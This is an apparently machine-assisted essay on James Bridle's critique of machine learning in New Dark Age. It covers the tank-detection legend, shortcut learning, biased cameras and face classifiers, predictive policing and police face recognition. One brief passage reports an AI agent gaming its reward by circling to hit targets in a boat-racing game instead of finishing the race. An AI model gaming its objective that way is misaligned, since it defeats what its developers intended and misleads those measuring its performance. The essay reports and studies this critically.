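# James Bridle on bias and opacity in machine learning in New Dark Age

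## The book and the argument of its chapter on cognition

James Bridle (born 1980) is a British writer and artist whose work deals with technology and its effects on culture and politics. Bridle took a master's degree in computer science and cognitive science at University College London, with a 2004 dissertation on creative uses of artificial intelligence. Their first book, *New Dark Age* (2018), starts from the paradox that people have access to more information than any earlier generation, yet understand less and less of the systems they live among. Bridle traces this to the belief that quantitative data can give a coherent picture of the world, and that computation then shows people how to act in it.

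Bridle's name for the belief is computational thinking. In "Chasm", the opening chapter of *New Dark Age*, they build the term on an older one, solutionism, which is the view that computation can solve any given problem. Computational thinking goes a step further. It is the assumption, often unconscious, that the world really is the kind of thing a computer can describe and manage, so that people lose the ability to talk about it in any other terms. (Computer science teachers use the same phrase in a friendlier sense, for the skill of breaking a problem into steps that a machine could carry out. Bridle does not mean that.)

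Bridle's alternative is "systemic literacy". Learning to code is a good start, they write, but knowing how to plumb a sink doesn't mean understanding water tables, ageing pipes and social policy. Someone literate in systems asks where a system came from, who designed it and for what, and which of those intentions still shape it. They also accept that full understanding is often impossible, and keep thinking and criticising without it. This acceptance is in tension with the sixth chapter, "Cognition", in which Bridle proposes a law that any intelligent machine must be able to explain itself to humans. The chapter is about machine learning, mostly neural networks.

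### How a network is trained and tested

A neural network is a program made of units joined by weighted connections. Suppose someone wants a network that can tell photographs that contain a bicycle from photographs that don't. They collect 100 of each kind, label them 1 (bicycle) or 0 (no bicycle), and set half of each kind aside. The program receives each photograph as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each point. Each unit in the first layer multiplies those numbers by its weights, adds up the products and passes the result through a simple function to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. The last unit outputs a number between 0 and 1. The weights start out random, so the first answers are no better than guesses.

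Training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's error. If the network gives 0.3 for a photograph that does show a bicycle, it is off by 0.7, because the right answer is 1. The training procedure works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would make the error larger or smaller, then moves the weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Each weight *w* becomes *w* − η × ∂*E*/∂*w*, where *E* is a measure of the error and η is a small step size. The procedure repeats this many times over the 100 training photographs, until the outputs fit the labels. Nobody writes a rule about wheels or handlebars, and the network learns only from the training data.

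A network that fits its training data may only have memorised them, so the other 100 photographs were kept out of training for a held-out test. If the network classifies 97 of them correctly, it has learned something that carries over to new photographs, but the test cannot show that it has learned to recognise bicycles. The held-out photographs came from the same collection, and if the photographer shot every bicycle on pavement and everything else on grass, a network could score 97 by detecting pavement. A feature like this, which predicts the right answer in the collected data but not in the world, is called a shortcut. Bridle describes the same procedure, with the same numbers of pictures, in the story that opens "Cognition", where an army network passes its test and then fails to find tanks in the field.

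### The Perceptron and the quarrel over symbols

Bridle traces the method back to the Perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed for the US Office of Naval Research. *New Dark Age* describes it as a physical machine with 400 light-detecting cells wired at random to switches that changed their response with every run.

Rosenblatt's *The Perceptron* (1958) sets out the theory behind it. Light-sensitive points send on-or-off signals to a layer of "association" units. Some connections excite a unit and others inhibit it, and the unit fires if the excitation minus the inhibition reaches a threshold. The association units feed a set of responses, and the response that receives the strongest total signal suppresses the others. At first, chance determines which response wins. But the units that were active gain in "value", meaning that their signals count for more from then on,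 so the same picture is more likely to bring the same response next time. The machine learns only through this change in value, and it stores no copy of the picture.

In 1958 the New York Times reported that the Navy expected a computer that would walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious. It also said that later perceptrons would recognise people, call out their names and translate speech instantly. Bridle quotes the report to show that inflated claims about neural networks are as old as the networks themselves, and says that today's advocates are repeating them. The comparison is less damning than it was in 2018, since phones now routinely recognise faces and translate speech, though the predictions of consciousness and reproduction have not come true.

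Some of Bridle's history needs correcting. They date the public presentation of the Mark I Perceptron to 1958, but a chronology in KubeDojo's *Chapter 14* dates the machine's operating manual to February 1960 and the Navy's photographs of it reading letters to June of that year, so the headlines probably came before the hardware was finished. The machine was also not "the original neural network". The usual account, which *Neural Networks* (Dhaliwal, Lepage-Richer and Suchman, 2024) summarises before challenging it, begins in 1943 with Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who modelled the mind as a set of interacting two-state neurons.

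The Perceptron was based on connectionism, the view that intelligence arises from connections between simple units. Connectionism's opponents, the symbolists, held that intelligence consists of applying rules to symbols, and that a machine needs some knowledge of the world before it can reason about it. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made the symbolist case against Rosenblatt's approach, and most researchers dropped it until psychologists and computer scientists revived it in the 1980s. Bridle overstates the effect of this quarrel in saying that it produced "AI winters" with no progress at all for many years. Rosenblatt's biographers say that neural networks went on developing through the 1980s and 1990s, and found productive uses, while most of the field regarded them as a dead end. Dartmouth Libraries' *Writing Frank Rosenblatt Back Into AI History* reprints the passage.

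Bridle is more perceptive about what the quarrel meant. They write that it concerned not only what intelligence is but "what is intelligible about intelligence", and Rosenblatt's paper supports this. It contrasts two theories of memory. In the first, the brain stores coded images, so anyone who knew the code could in principle work out exactly what an organism remembers. Rosenblatt held the second, in which the brain stores only altered connections and there is no simple code for recovering the original picture. Rosenblatt therefore accepted from the outset that a network's contents would be difficult to read.

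### The parallel with Hayek

In 1952 Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian-born economist whom Bridle calls the father of neoliberalism, published *The Sensory Order*, a book of theoretical psychology that describes the mind as a network of connections. In his economics, Hayek argued that no single mind can hold all the knowledge an economy needs, because that knowledge is scattered among individuals who each have only part of it, and that the market coordinates it without anyone seeing the whole. Bridle sees one outlook in both theories, and writes that the main proponents of neural networks today share Hayek's belief in a natural order that emerges by itself once human bias is absent.

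The historical half of this is well supported. Rosenblatt named Hayek and the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb as the sources of the most suggestive earlier work. Pasquinelli (2021), in *How to Make a Class*, calls *The Sensory Order* the first systematic treatise on connectionism and argues that Hayek's theory of mind served to support an ideological view of the market. Halpern (2025), in *Models, Markets, and Artificial Intelligence*, gives a similar account but differs from Bridle on where the idea came from. She says Hayek inherited it directly from Hebb, whose book appeared in 1949, while Bridle says Hayek had formulated his ideas in the 1920s. Both could be partly right, if Hayek had the outline early and took support from Hebb later.

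In *Hayek, Connectionism, and Scientific Naturalism* (2011), Joshua Rust argues that commentators have ["wrongly shoehorned"](Rust) Hayek into the connectionist camp. He grants that Hayek's scheme resembles modern connectionism but holds that the two were meant to answer different questions.

 Rust's objection weakens the label more than the lineage, since Rosenblatt drew on Hayek whatever question Hayek was asking.

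Historians of the field raise the broader difficulty that neural networks have never belonged to one worldview. Dhaliwal and colleagues describe them as an unstable object that took on many meanings, and list writers who described governments, corporations and whole societies as neural networks. One of those writers, the British management theorist Stafford Beer, also worked for Salvador Allende's socialist government in Chile. Lindquist (2026), in *Weird A.I.*, adds that the mid-century builders of neural networks deliberately made room for intuition, emotion and nonrational thought, which is hard to reconcile with a view of them as devoted to calculation.

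Bridle's claim about the present is the weakest part of the argument. As evidence of what today's advocates believe, the chapter offers remarks by Google's leaders, who express confidence in what machines will be able to do, not faith in a spontaneous order. Two researchers who built a face classifier did declare their software free of bias, but that doesn't show the belief is widespread. Bridle's wording also fits Hayek badly, because in Halpern's account Hayek's market works by combining many limited, subjective views that overlap, and doesn't need unbiased people. Rosenblatt wrote that the structure of a perceiving system and the environment it meets will largely determine the classes into which it divides the world. A reader who accepted this would expect a network to reflect its design and its data, which is close to what Bridle argues next.

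### Three separate claims

"Cognition" runs several arguments together, and they call for different evidence.

One claim is that a network may learn something other than what its makers meant it to learn. The tank story illustrates this, as would the bicycle detector that responds to pavement. People can check for such shortcuts case by case by testing the network on pictures from a different place or time.

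Bridle also argues that these systems appear neutral but carry their makers' assumptions and the inequalities of the past. This is encoded bias, and it can enter through design, data, labels or testing. The chapter's examples are cameras, face classifiers and police software. If the labels record an unjust practice, even a network that learns them perfectly will reproduce the injustice, and so will a short formula that anyone can read.

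Bridle's most ambitious claim is that some machine decisions lie beyond human understanding. Bridle distinguishes this problem from bias, writing that biased systems are, "given enough time and thought, amenable to our understanding", whereas machines such as the Go program AlphaGo reach decisions by processes utterly unlike human thought. Leo Hollis, writing for the book's publisher, Verso Books, took its real and more disturbing message to be that people may never know what goes on inside an AI. But the chapter moves between two claims, that nobody yet understands how a network reached an answer and that nobody ever could. The first describes the state of research, and work on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside trained networks, could overturn it. The second concerns the limits of human minds, and present ignorance does not establish it. The tank story doesn't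 support it either, since it ends with investigators working out what the network had learned.

### Bridle's later writing

In *Ways of Being* (2022) Bridle kept the view that machine intelligence is alien but changed their mind about what follows from it. The book argues that people have defined intelligence as whatever humans do, and so have failed to recognise it elsewhere. In *An Ecological Technology*, a conversation with Emmanuel Vaughan-Lee, Bridle's favourite example is the gibbon. For decades gibbons ignored the sticks that experimenters gave them for reaching food, and seemed less intelligent than other apes. Then someone hung the sticks from the ceiling, and the gibbons, which live in trees and look upwards, used them at once.

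In the same conversation Bridle still calls deep learning "kind of inscrutable", but treats this as a sign that there are many ways of being intelligent. They now criticise "corporate AI", meaning systems that companies build in their own image, acquisitive and intent on control. In the 2018 chapter, Bridle had written that the result of opacity is "always and inevitably violence". They now describe the wish to know everything as a form of domination, and ask people to trust some of what they cannot know. This is a substantial revision, though Bridle had already recommended living with some unknowing in the earlier book.

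Verso issued a new edition of *New Dark Age* in March 2023 (on the 14th, according to the bookseller City Lights). Hollis says the new material covers the image generator DALL-E, the threat to privacy from the mass of pictures behind it, the relation of AI to colonialism, and efforts to preserve disappearing languages. Powell's review of that edition, *James Bridle, 'New Dark Age'*, highlights the afterword's charge that such programs rest on the "wholesale appropriation of existing images" and erode ideas of human agency and creativity. Bridle's essay "The stupidity of AI", published in the Guardian the same month, also makes the charge of appropriation and warns that it could be dangerous to believe these programs are actually intelligent. Bridle's complaint here is more about who owns the training data and who profits from them than about whether anyone can follow the machine's reasoning.

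Bridle's website now describes them as a writer, artist and carpenter who lives on a Mediterranean island and works mostly on self-built housing, community energy and water management. Their next book is about learning to build in uncertain times.

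## The story of the network that learned the weather instead of the tanks

"Cognition" opens with the US Army trying to spot enemy tanks hidden in a forest. In Bridle's telling, soldiers hide tanks among the trees, and a photographer takes 100 pictures of them and 100 of the forest without them. A neural network trains on 50 pictures of each kind and classifies the other 100 correctly. But when the army tests it at a training ground with a new set of tanks, it does no better than chance. Investigators find that the network had learned to tell sunny weather from cloudy, because the photographer had taken all the tank pictures on a clear morning and the pictures of the empty forest that afternoon, after the sky had clouded over.

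### Why the held-out test misses the mistake

Suppose the network has learned the rule "if the picture is bright, answer tank". A network can easily learn this rule, because a single unit that weights every point of the picture equally computes average brightness. The table shows the results of applying the rule to the 100 held-out photographs and to 100 photographs from the field, where tanks are as likely to be under cloud as in sunshine.

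| Photograph | Answer from the brightness rule | Number in the held-out test | Number in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank, sunny | Tank (right) | 50 | 25 |
| Tank, cloudy | No tank (wrong) | 0 | 25 |
| No tank, sunny | Tank (wrong) | 0 | 25 |
| No tank, cloudy | No tank (right) | 50 | 25 |
| Score | | 100% | 50% |

The rule's 50% accuracy doesn't depend on how often the sun shines. If half the photographs contain tanks, and *p* is the share of tank pictures that are sunny and *q* the share of empty ones that are sunny, the rule's accuracy is ½(*p* + 1 − *q*). In the army's collection, *p* is 1 and *q* is 0, so the accuracy is 100%. Wherever weather and tanks are unrelated, *p* equals *q*, so the accuracy is 50% in both sunny Arizona and cloudy Scotland.

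A network that really detected tanks would give the same answers as this one for all 200 photographs. The two would disagree only about a tank under cloud or an empty forest in sunshine, and the collection contains neither. So nobody could tell the two apart by scoring them on these photographs, however they divided the pictures, and thousands more taken on the same schedule wouldn't help. The army needed pictures in which the weather and the tanks no longer went together. A dozen photographs of tanks under cloud would have exposed the brightness rule, because it gets every one of them wrong.

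### Where the story came from

Bridle calls the story "probably apocryphal" and says that it recurs throughout the academic literature on machine learning. The only source for it in the notes to *New Dark Age*, though, is Jeff Kaufman's 2015 blog post *Detecting Tanks*. Kaufman gives the same numbers as Bridle but the opposite weather, with the tanks under cloud and the empty forest in sunshine. He thought someone had probably made the story up to illustrate a common mistake. Even early tellers called it a legend or possibly apocryphal, and nobody who worked on such a project had come forward to correct it. The story also lets listeners feel cleverer than the experts.

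The oldest printed version that Kaufman found is in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (1992), by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart. They introduced it as "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications" and gave no source. In their version, as in Bridle's, the tanks are in sunshine. Kaufman noticed that Hubert Dreyfus printed nearly the same passage in a book published the same year but left out the words "the legend of".

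In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the writer Gwern Branwen collects versions of the story from several decades, which contradict one another on almost every point. The research takes place in the 1960s, in the 1980s or during the Gulf War. The network has to tell tanks from empty forest, American tanks from Russian ones, or real tanks from plywood cutouts. In the version Marvin Minsky told in 2011, the photographs differed because of how two rolls of film were developed, not because of the weather. In a version from a lecture at Rice University, robot tanks did nothing on sunny days and opened fire on hazy ones. One man remembered hearing the story in 1984 with pigeons in place of the network.

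Branwen's best candidate for the story's origin is a question the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked after a talk. In a 2013 email, Fredkin wrote that the story came from him. About half a century earlier, he had attended a meeting in Los Angeles where a speaker described a network that could detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin stood up and said that the picture with tanks was obviously from a sunny day and the one without them from a cloudy day. He suggested that perhaps the network had only learned to tell bright from dim, but he did not say in the email that anyone had checked this.

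The talk Fredkin heard may have been about work by Laveen Kanal and Neal Randall, who published a paper in 1964 on recognising tanks in aerial photographs. This is a guess, though a reasonable one. Their paper reports no such failure. Kanal recalled in 1991 that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, which would explain why nobody published a rebuttal. Branwen also points to an earlier report on the same project, which describes a processing step that compares each point of a picture with its neighbours. This step discards overall brightness, so the network may never have had the clue Fredkin suspected it was using. Branwen suggests that people began repeating Fredkin's question as a statement of fact, and that later tellers added the failed test and the embarrassed army.

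Bridle's own publisher was less cautious. In the editor's letter for the 2023 edition of *New Dark Age*, Leo Hollis tells the story as a real US military experiment, with thousands of images of woods and fields, "from every possible angle, day and night". The added detail undermines the story, because if the pictures with and without tanks both covered day and night, brightness would not have separated them.

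### What the story can support

Bridle concludes from the tank story in *New Dark Age* that whatever artificial intelligence becomes, it will be "fundamentally different, and ultimately inscrutable, to us". Yet the investigators in the story find the cause of the network's failure, and anyone can understand it. Hollis's letter has the same problem, since Hollis writes that "we will never fathom what a machine is learning" just before explaining what one had learned.

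Bridle could reply that the investigators never looked inside the network. They guessed from the photographs, which fits Bridle's remark that people "can only adjudicate the results". That is fair, but here the results were enough. The army had planned its photography badly, and a better plan would have prevented the problem without anyone understanding the network's weights.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus used the tale for an argument closer to Bridle's, and a better one. They point out that any set of examples fits more than one rule, just as the number sequences in intelligence tests have more than one possible continuation. People agree on the answer because they share a sense of what is simple and reasonable. A network that sorts pictures by sunshine has arguably generalised, but with a different definition of "the same type" from the start. They concluded that a network would need the human brain's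 size, structure and even socialisation to generalise as people do. This is a serious reason to expect networks to classify in unexpected ways, but it doesn't show that people can't discover what those ways are.

Shortcuts can be much harder to discover than in the tank story. In *Mask of Truth*, researchers hid parts of medical images and measured how well networks still diagnosed them. With chest X-rays, the scores gave strong evidence that the networks relied on irrelevant parts of the image. With eye photographs used to detect glaucoma, the scores showed no sign of a shortcut. A tool for explaining the network's decisions was not a reliable check either, because a network can focus on the correct region and still use the wrong feature. Some shortcuts may therefore escape people who are looking for them, which supports Bridle's pessimism better than the tank story does.

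### Branwen's objection and the documented cases

Branwen thinks people should stop telling the story, even as a parable, partly because this exact mistake is now unlikely. Engineers routinely standardise the brightness of pictures and train networks on randomly lightened or darkened copies. They also tend to start from a network already trained on a million varied photographs. A map of the areas that influenced the network's answer would quickly show that it was ignoring the tank. Branwen accepts that networks lose accuracy on pictures from a new source, but argues that the loss is usually partial. In one experiment from 2011, the score of a program that recognised cars fell from 57% to 36% when researchers moved it from one collection of photographs to another.

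The other objections concern what the story teaches. A myth can't show how common or serious shortcuts are, and people who build tools for finding them need real failures to practise on. The story also makes neural networks seem like toys whose failures are funny and easy to spot. Branwen also considers bad data a smaller danger than a badly chosen goal. OpenAI once trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The boat went round in circles hitting targets and never finished the race. More representative data would not have helped, because the program was doing what its makers had rewarded.

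All this is a good reason to tell a true story instead, and one of the best is on Branwen's own page. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich was training a classifier to recognise 54 classes of insects. The specimens sat in vials of alcohol, in boxes sorted by class, and the students he had hired photographed one box at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol, with different patterns on different days. The classifier did surprisingly well until a map of what it was responding to showed that it was reading the bubbles and ignoring the insects. Dietterich's advice was to randomise the order always, "even if you don't know what you are controlling for". (Branwen lists as another possible case a face classifier for picking out criminals, whose two sets of photographs came from different kinds of source.)

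A medical imaging experiment resembles the tank story even more closely. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into the body and records the ultrasound the tissue gives off as it absorbs the light. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) reports that four scanners of the same model left distinct traces in their images, such as streaks from broken sensors. After the researchers corrected the traces they could see, a network could still identify which scanner had produced a patient's image, scoring a perfect 1.0 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Given a patch three millimetres square, about 1% of the picture, it scored 0.98.

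They then trained networks to diagnose peripheral artery disease, varying how strongly the disease was correlated with the scanner used. Their measure of this correlation, φ, is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 or −1 when the scanner fully predicts the diagnosis. On this measure, the army's photographs would score 1 and conditions in the field 0. One network was trained at −0.5, which means that, if the groups are of equal size, three-quarters of the images from one scanner and a quarter of those from the other show ill patients. The network did well on test images with the same correlation or a stronger one, but its score fell steadily as the correlation weakened and then reversed. The score of a network trained at 0 held steady throughout. At the extreme, networks classified everyone on one scanner as ill and everyone on the other as healthy. Bender and colleagues set these correlations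 on purpose, so their results show how networks come to rely on a shortcut, but show little about how often this happens by accident.

Networks do sometimes learn the wrong cue by accident. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) recounts an earlier study of a classifier for collapsed lungs, which scored 0.940 on X-rays that showed a chest drain and 0.770 on those that didn't, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. Doctors insert the drain to treat the condition, so the classifier did best on patients whose doctors had already found it. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) cites a test for Alzheimer's that reached nearly 100% accuracy on a set of speech recordings using only the silences. Branwen asked why, if the problem is so common, people can't name many systems in use that it has made entirely useless. These cases don't fully answer that question, since both come from research and the lung classifier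 still beat guessing on X-rays without a drain. Still, a drop from 0.940 to 0.770 would matter a good deal in a hospital.

Larger and newer models still rely on shortcuts. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 models that learn by matching pictures with text. One test asks whether a car is a city type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a pickup. Each picture is a composite that places the car against a city or country background, beside a city or country object, such as a traffic light or a cow. A model's score is its accuracy on the worst of the eight possible combinations. Two models with almost identical results on a standard test of object recognition (83.1% and 83.0%) scored 86.4% and 31.2% on this one, where guessing would score about 50%.

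Model size barely correlated with this score (0.05), though it did correlate with better object recognition (0.68). The training data mattered much more. Models trained on about two billion carefully selected pictures averaged 78.7%, while those trained on a similar number of unfiltered pictures averaged 54.1%. This agrees with the plain reading of the tank story, that the remedy lies mostly in how people collect their examples.

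The models in that study are small beside today's leading chatbots. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 larger models that can answer questions about pictures on 124 misleading patterns, and found that even the best often relied on these patterns. Extra training on artificial examples helped the models with unfamiliar patterns but made them worse overall. *MIRAGE* (2026) found a related weakness in the tests that companies use to show that their most advanced models can see. The researchers asked the questions without the pictures. In every combination of model and test, accuracy without the pictures was greater than the gain from adding them. A model that scored 70% with the pictures, for example, must have scored more than 35% without them.

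## How makers' assumptions enter cameras, face classifiers and police software

Bridle's examples of encoded bias in "Cognition" are a film stock, two digital cameras, a face classifier and a program that tells police where to patrol. Assumptions can enter such a system when its makers choose a category, collect examples, label them or decide whom to test it on, and when someone uses it. Bridle does not distinguish between these steps, but they need different remedies. Testing the cameras on a wider range of faces would probably have exposed their faults, but similar testing would not have fixed the classifier, because its category was unsound.

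### Choosing the category "criminal"

In *Automated Inference on Criminality Using Face Images*, the engineers Wu and Zhang (2016) tested whether software could tell criminals from other people by their faces. They collected 1,856 ID photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55 with no beards or scars, and classed 1,126 of the men as non-criminals and 730 as criminals. They trained four kinds of classifier, each time using nine-tenths of the photographs for training and the rest for testing. The best, a neural network, got 89.51% right. A program that always answered "non-criminal" would have got 61% right.

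Wu and Zhang wrote that they had expected to refute the old belief that faces reveal character, but they took their result as evidence for it. They also claimed that a classifier, unlike a human judge, has "no biases whatsoever due to past experience, race, religion, political doctrine, gender, age".

Bridle replies in *New Dark Age* that the idea of criminality is itself a legacy of nineteenth-century moral philosophy. *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (Bowyer, King and colleagues, 2020) turns this objection into a practical problem. Someone building a classifier might have five photographs of one man, taken before he ever thinks of committing a crime, after he decides to, after he does it, in prison, and after his release. The builder has to decide which to label "criminal". Labelling all five assumes that criminals are born, while labelling only the later ones assumes that a decision,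 a deed or a verdict changes a man's face. The label would also depend on local law, since smoking marijuana is a crime in some US states and not in others. Better photographs or a bigger network wouldn't solve these problems.

### Collecting and labelling the photographs

Bridle describes the 730 men as convicted criminals whose photographs came from courts and police departments, but 330 of them were wanted suspects whose pictures the police had published. Nearly half of the men may therefore never have stood trial. Even a conviction is only a court's decision. If judges are more likely to convict men with a certain look, a classifier can score well by repeating the judges' prejudice. In their 2017 reply to critics, *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, Wu and Zhang admitted that treating convictions as the truth had been "a serious oversight".

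The reply also contains a detail that Bridle's chapter omits. The criminals' photographs were all government-issued portraits, while most of the others were taken by organisations such as estate agents and law firms for their websites. A law firm, unlike a government office, has a reason to make its staff look approachable. The type of source therefore matched the label almost perfectly, much as the weather did in the tank story.

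Wu and Zhang's measurements fit this explanation. The angle between the tip of the nose and the two corners of the mouth was about a fifth smaller in the criminals. A slight smile widens the mouth, so smiling among the non-criminals would produce this difference. Some critics saw hints of a smile in the non-criminal faces. Wu and Zhang answered that their Chinese students and colleagues saw none, only faces that looked "somewhat more relaxed". Bridle treats this exchange as one about race and culture, but a network could tell the two groups apart by how relaxed the faces look, even if nobody is smiling.

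They did try to rule out shortcuts. They cropped the faces, evened out the brightness, and added random noise to mask traces of particular cameras. With the most noise, the network's accuracy fell to 76.88%, still well above 61%. Classifiers that used only the positions of points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth lost between two and six percentage points of accuracy. This is decent evidence that camera traces don't explain the results, but it can't rule out facial expression, because a smile moves the corners of the mouth.

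In another check they assigned the labels at random, and average accuracy dropped to 48%. This shows that the classifiers hadn't simply memorised the pictures. But random labels also break the link between label and source, so a classifier that relied entirely on the source would have failed too. They also couldn't control for social class, and they guessed that accuracy would drop if they did.

Bowyer and colleagues used other photographs to show how easily such a result can arise. They trained a simple classifier to separate police mugshots from a standard collection of ordinary faces, and it scored 95.86% on a held-out test. They then gave it 689 pictures from a third collection, in which they expected almost nobody to have a conviction, and it classified 63% of them as criminals. This doesn't prove that Wu and Zhang's network made the same mistake, since Wu and Zhang had prepared their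 pictures more carefully. Bowyer and colleagues suggest a fairer test using pairs of identical twins in which only one twin has a criminal record.

### Testing on too few kinds of people

Bridle's camera examples mostly concern testing. According to *New Dark Age*, from the 1950s Kodak sent out test cards for calibrating its film, which showed a white woman and the word "Normal". A technician who adjusted the colours until she looked right would get no warning that darker skin looked wrong, so the bias didn't require anyone to intend harm. Bridle says Kodak dealt with the problem only when two big customers, the confectionery and furniture industries, complained that dark chocolate and dark chairs were hard to photograph.

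In 2009 Joz Wang, a Taiwanese-American consultant, tried to take a family picture with a new Nikon Coolpix S630, and the camera kept displaying "Did someone blink?" The same year, a black employee of a Texas dealership posted a video of a Hewlett-Packard webcam that zoomed in on his white colleague's face but failed to detect his own. Bridle thinks mostly white teams probably built and tested these products, and notes that Hewlett-Packard's American workforce was 6.74% black. The guess is reasonable, but a company-wide figure is weak evidence of who tested a webcam.

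*FRTE Demographics*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes two other ways face recognition fails for particular groups. Under-exposed pictures of dark-skinned people make the software miss true matches, and training data with too few people from a group can make it mistake members of that group for one another. Whatever caused the failures in 2009, testers who had tried both cameras on a wider range of faces would very likely have noticed them.

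Bridle tells the story of the Polaroid ID-2 alongside Kodak's. The camera had a button that boosted the flash, which made it easier to photograph black people. South Africa's apartheid government used it for the passbooks that black South Africans called "handcuffs". Unlike in Kodak's case, the camera worked well on dark skin, and the harm came from how the government used it.

### Predictive policing and the earthquake formula

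An accurate system can still do harm in use, as Wu and Zhang's calculation for their own network illustrates. They put China's crime rate at 0.36% and the network's false positive rate at 7%. Among 100,000 men, the network would flag about 320 of the 360 criminals, along with nearly 7,000 innocent men. A man it flagged would have a 4.39% chance of being a criminal. They offered this calculation to calm their critics, and said they strongly opposed any practical use.

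PredPol was a product for daily use that forecast where crimes were most likely during the next shift, based on a police force's records of the time, place and type of each crime. Bridle writes that half of US police services already used such systems, but the notes to *New Dark Age* cite only PredPol's own website at that point. PredPol's method came from the study of earthquakes, in which aftershocks are frequent at first and then become rarer. Mathematicians at the University of California, Los Angeles, found a similar pattern in crime. Burglars return to streets they know, and one gang shooting provokes another.

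For each small area, the formula is

λ(*t*) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(*t* − *tᵢ*))

Here λ(*t*) is the rate of crime expected at time *t*, and μ is the area's background rate. Each earlier crime, recorded at time *tᵢ*, adds an amount that fades over time. θ is the average number of further crimes each crime leads to, and ω is the rate at which the effect fades. Race and income don't appear in the formula. An assumption enters with the data, because the formula can count only recorded crimes.

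Suppose districts A and B have equal amounts of crime, and residents of each report 50 crimes a week. Each district's weekly forecast starts from a background rate of 10. Each recorded crime adds 0.4 to the next week's forecast, 0.2 to the one after, and so on, halving each week, for a total of 0.8. As long as both districts record 50 crimes a week, both forecasts stay at 10 + 0.8 × 50 = 50. One week, by chance, A records 55. The police send their one spare patrol wherever the forecast is higher, and it records 20 crimes a week that nobody would have reported.

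| Week | Recorded in A | Recorded in B | Next forecast for A | Next forecast for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 50 | 52 | 50 |
| 2 | 70 | 50 | 59 | 50 |
| 3 | 70 | 50 | 62.5 | 50 |
| 4 | 70 | 50 | 64.3 | 50 |

Without the patrol, A's forecast would have fallen from 52 to 51 to 50.5 and soon returned to 50. With the patrol, it climbs towards 66, so A looks about a third more criminal than B. The patrol never visits B, so nobody finds the unreported crimes there.

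In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac looked for this effect by running PredPol's published formula on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. The formula would have sent officers mainly to poor and non-white neighbourhoods, and targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white ones, although surveys suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates. When Lum and Isaac added crimes to the records for the places where it would have sent police, its forecasts concentrated even more on those places.

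PredPol's developers replied that the product didn't use drug offences and relied on crimes that victims report, such as burglary. This is a good answer to the worked example, where the gap disappears if the data exclude the patrol's own 20 discoveries, but a less complete answer to encoded bias, since people who distrust the police may not report burglaries.

The developers also had experimental results. In *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (2015), George Mohler and colleagues reported that patrols following the program's forecasts in Los Angeles cut crime by an average of 7.4%, while patrols following human analysts' maps had no significant effect. In 2018, Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasek and Mohler analyzed arrests from the Los Angeles trial and found no significant difference in racial make-up between the two methods. This suggests that the program didn't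 make policing more unequal, but a comparison with existing practice can't show that policing was fair before.

The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in 2020. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023, after SoundThinking, a larger police-technology firm, took on some of its staff and patents. That year the news organisation The Markup checked 23,631 of Geolitica's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type.

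### Face recognition in police hands

Face recognition has improved enormously since Bridle wrote. In a police search, the software compares one photograph with a database and returns the faces whose similarity scores pass a threshold. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk by one of NIST's researchers, says that a leading algorithm will find the right person every time if that person is in the database and the pictures are recent and reasonably good. (He adds caveats, such as twins.)

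False match rates still differ greatly between groups. One algorithm that Grother presents wrongly matches photographs of two different Polish men aged 20 to 35 about once in 24,000 comparisons. At the same threshold, it wrongly matches photographs of two different men from Ghana about once in 1,550.

Searches of a whole database can show much wider gaps. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, gives an example in which searches for East Asian women who weren't in the database produced false matches about 200 times as often as searches for European women. For West African women, it was 19 times as often. The database held more than three times as many East Asian as East European women, which gave more chances for error, but not nearly enough to explain a factor of 200. It held fewer West African than East European women, so the number of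 women from each group can't explain that gap at all. In another example, the rate was no more than three times that for East European women, so police can reduce the problem by choosing their software carefully.

British police had the problem in a system they were already using. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, tested the software that searches the Police National Database, using pictures of 401 volunteers and about 180,000 custody photographs. NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the share of searches for people not in the database that wrongly returned somebody, at a threshold of 0.8:

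| Group | Searches with a false match |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

At a threshold of 0.9 there were no false matches. But the software found the right person in only 91.9% of searches, compared with 99.9% with no threshold, and did worst for black people, at 87%. NPL points out that a false match affects the person in the database, who becomes a possible suspect, not the unknown person in the search photograph.

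Police forces knew that the system was biased. They complained that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects, and successfully lobbied to keep the biased one, according to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The ICO, the UK's data regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. The Home Office says it has since bought an algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reported that testing would begin early in 2026.

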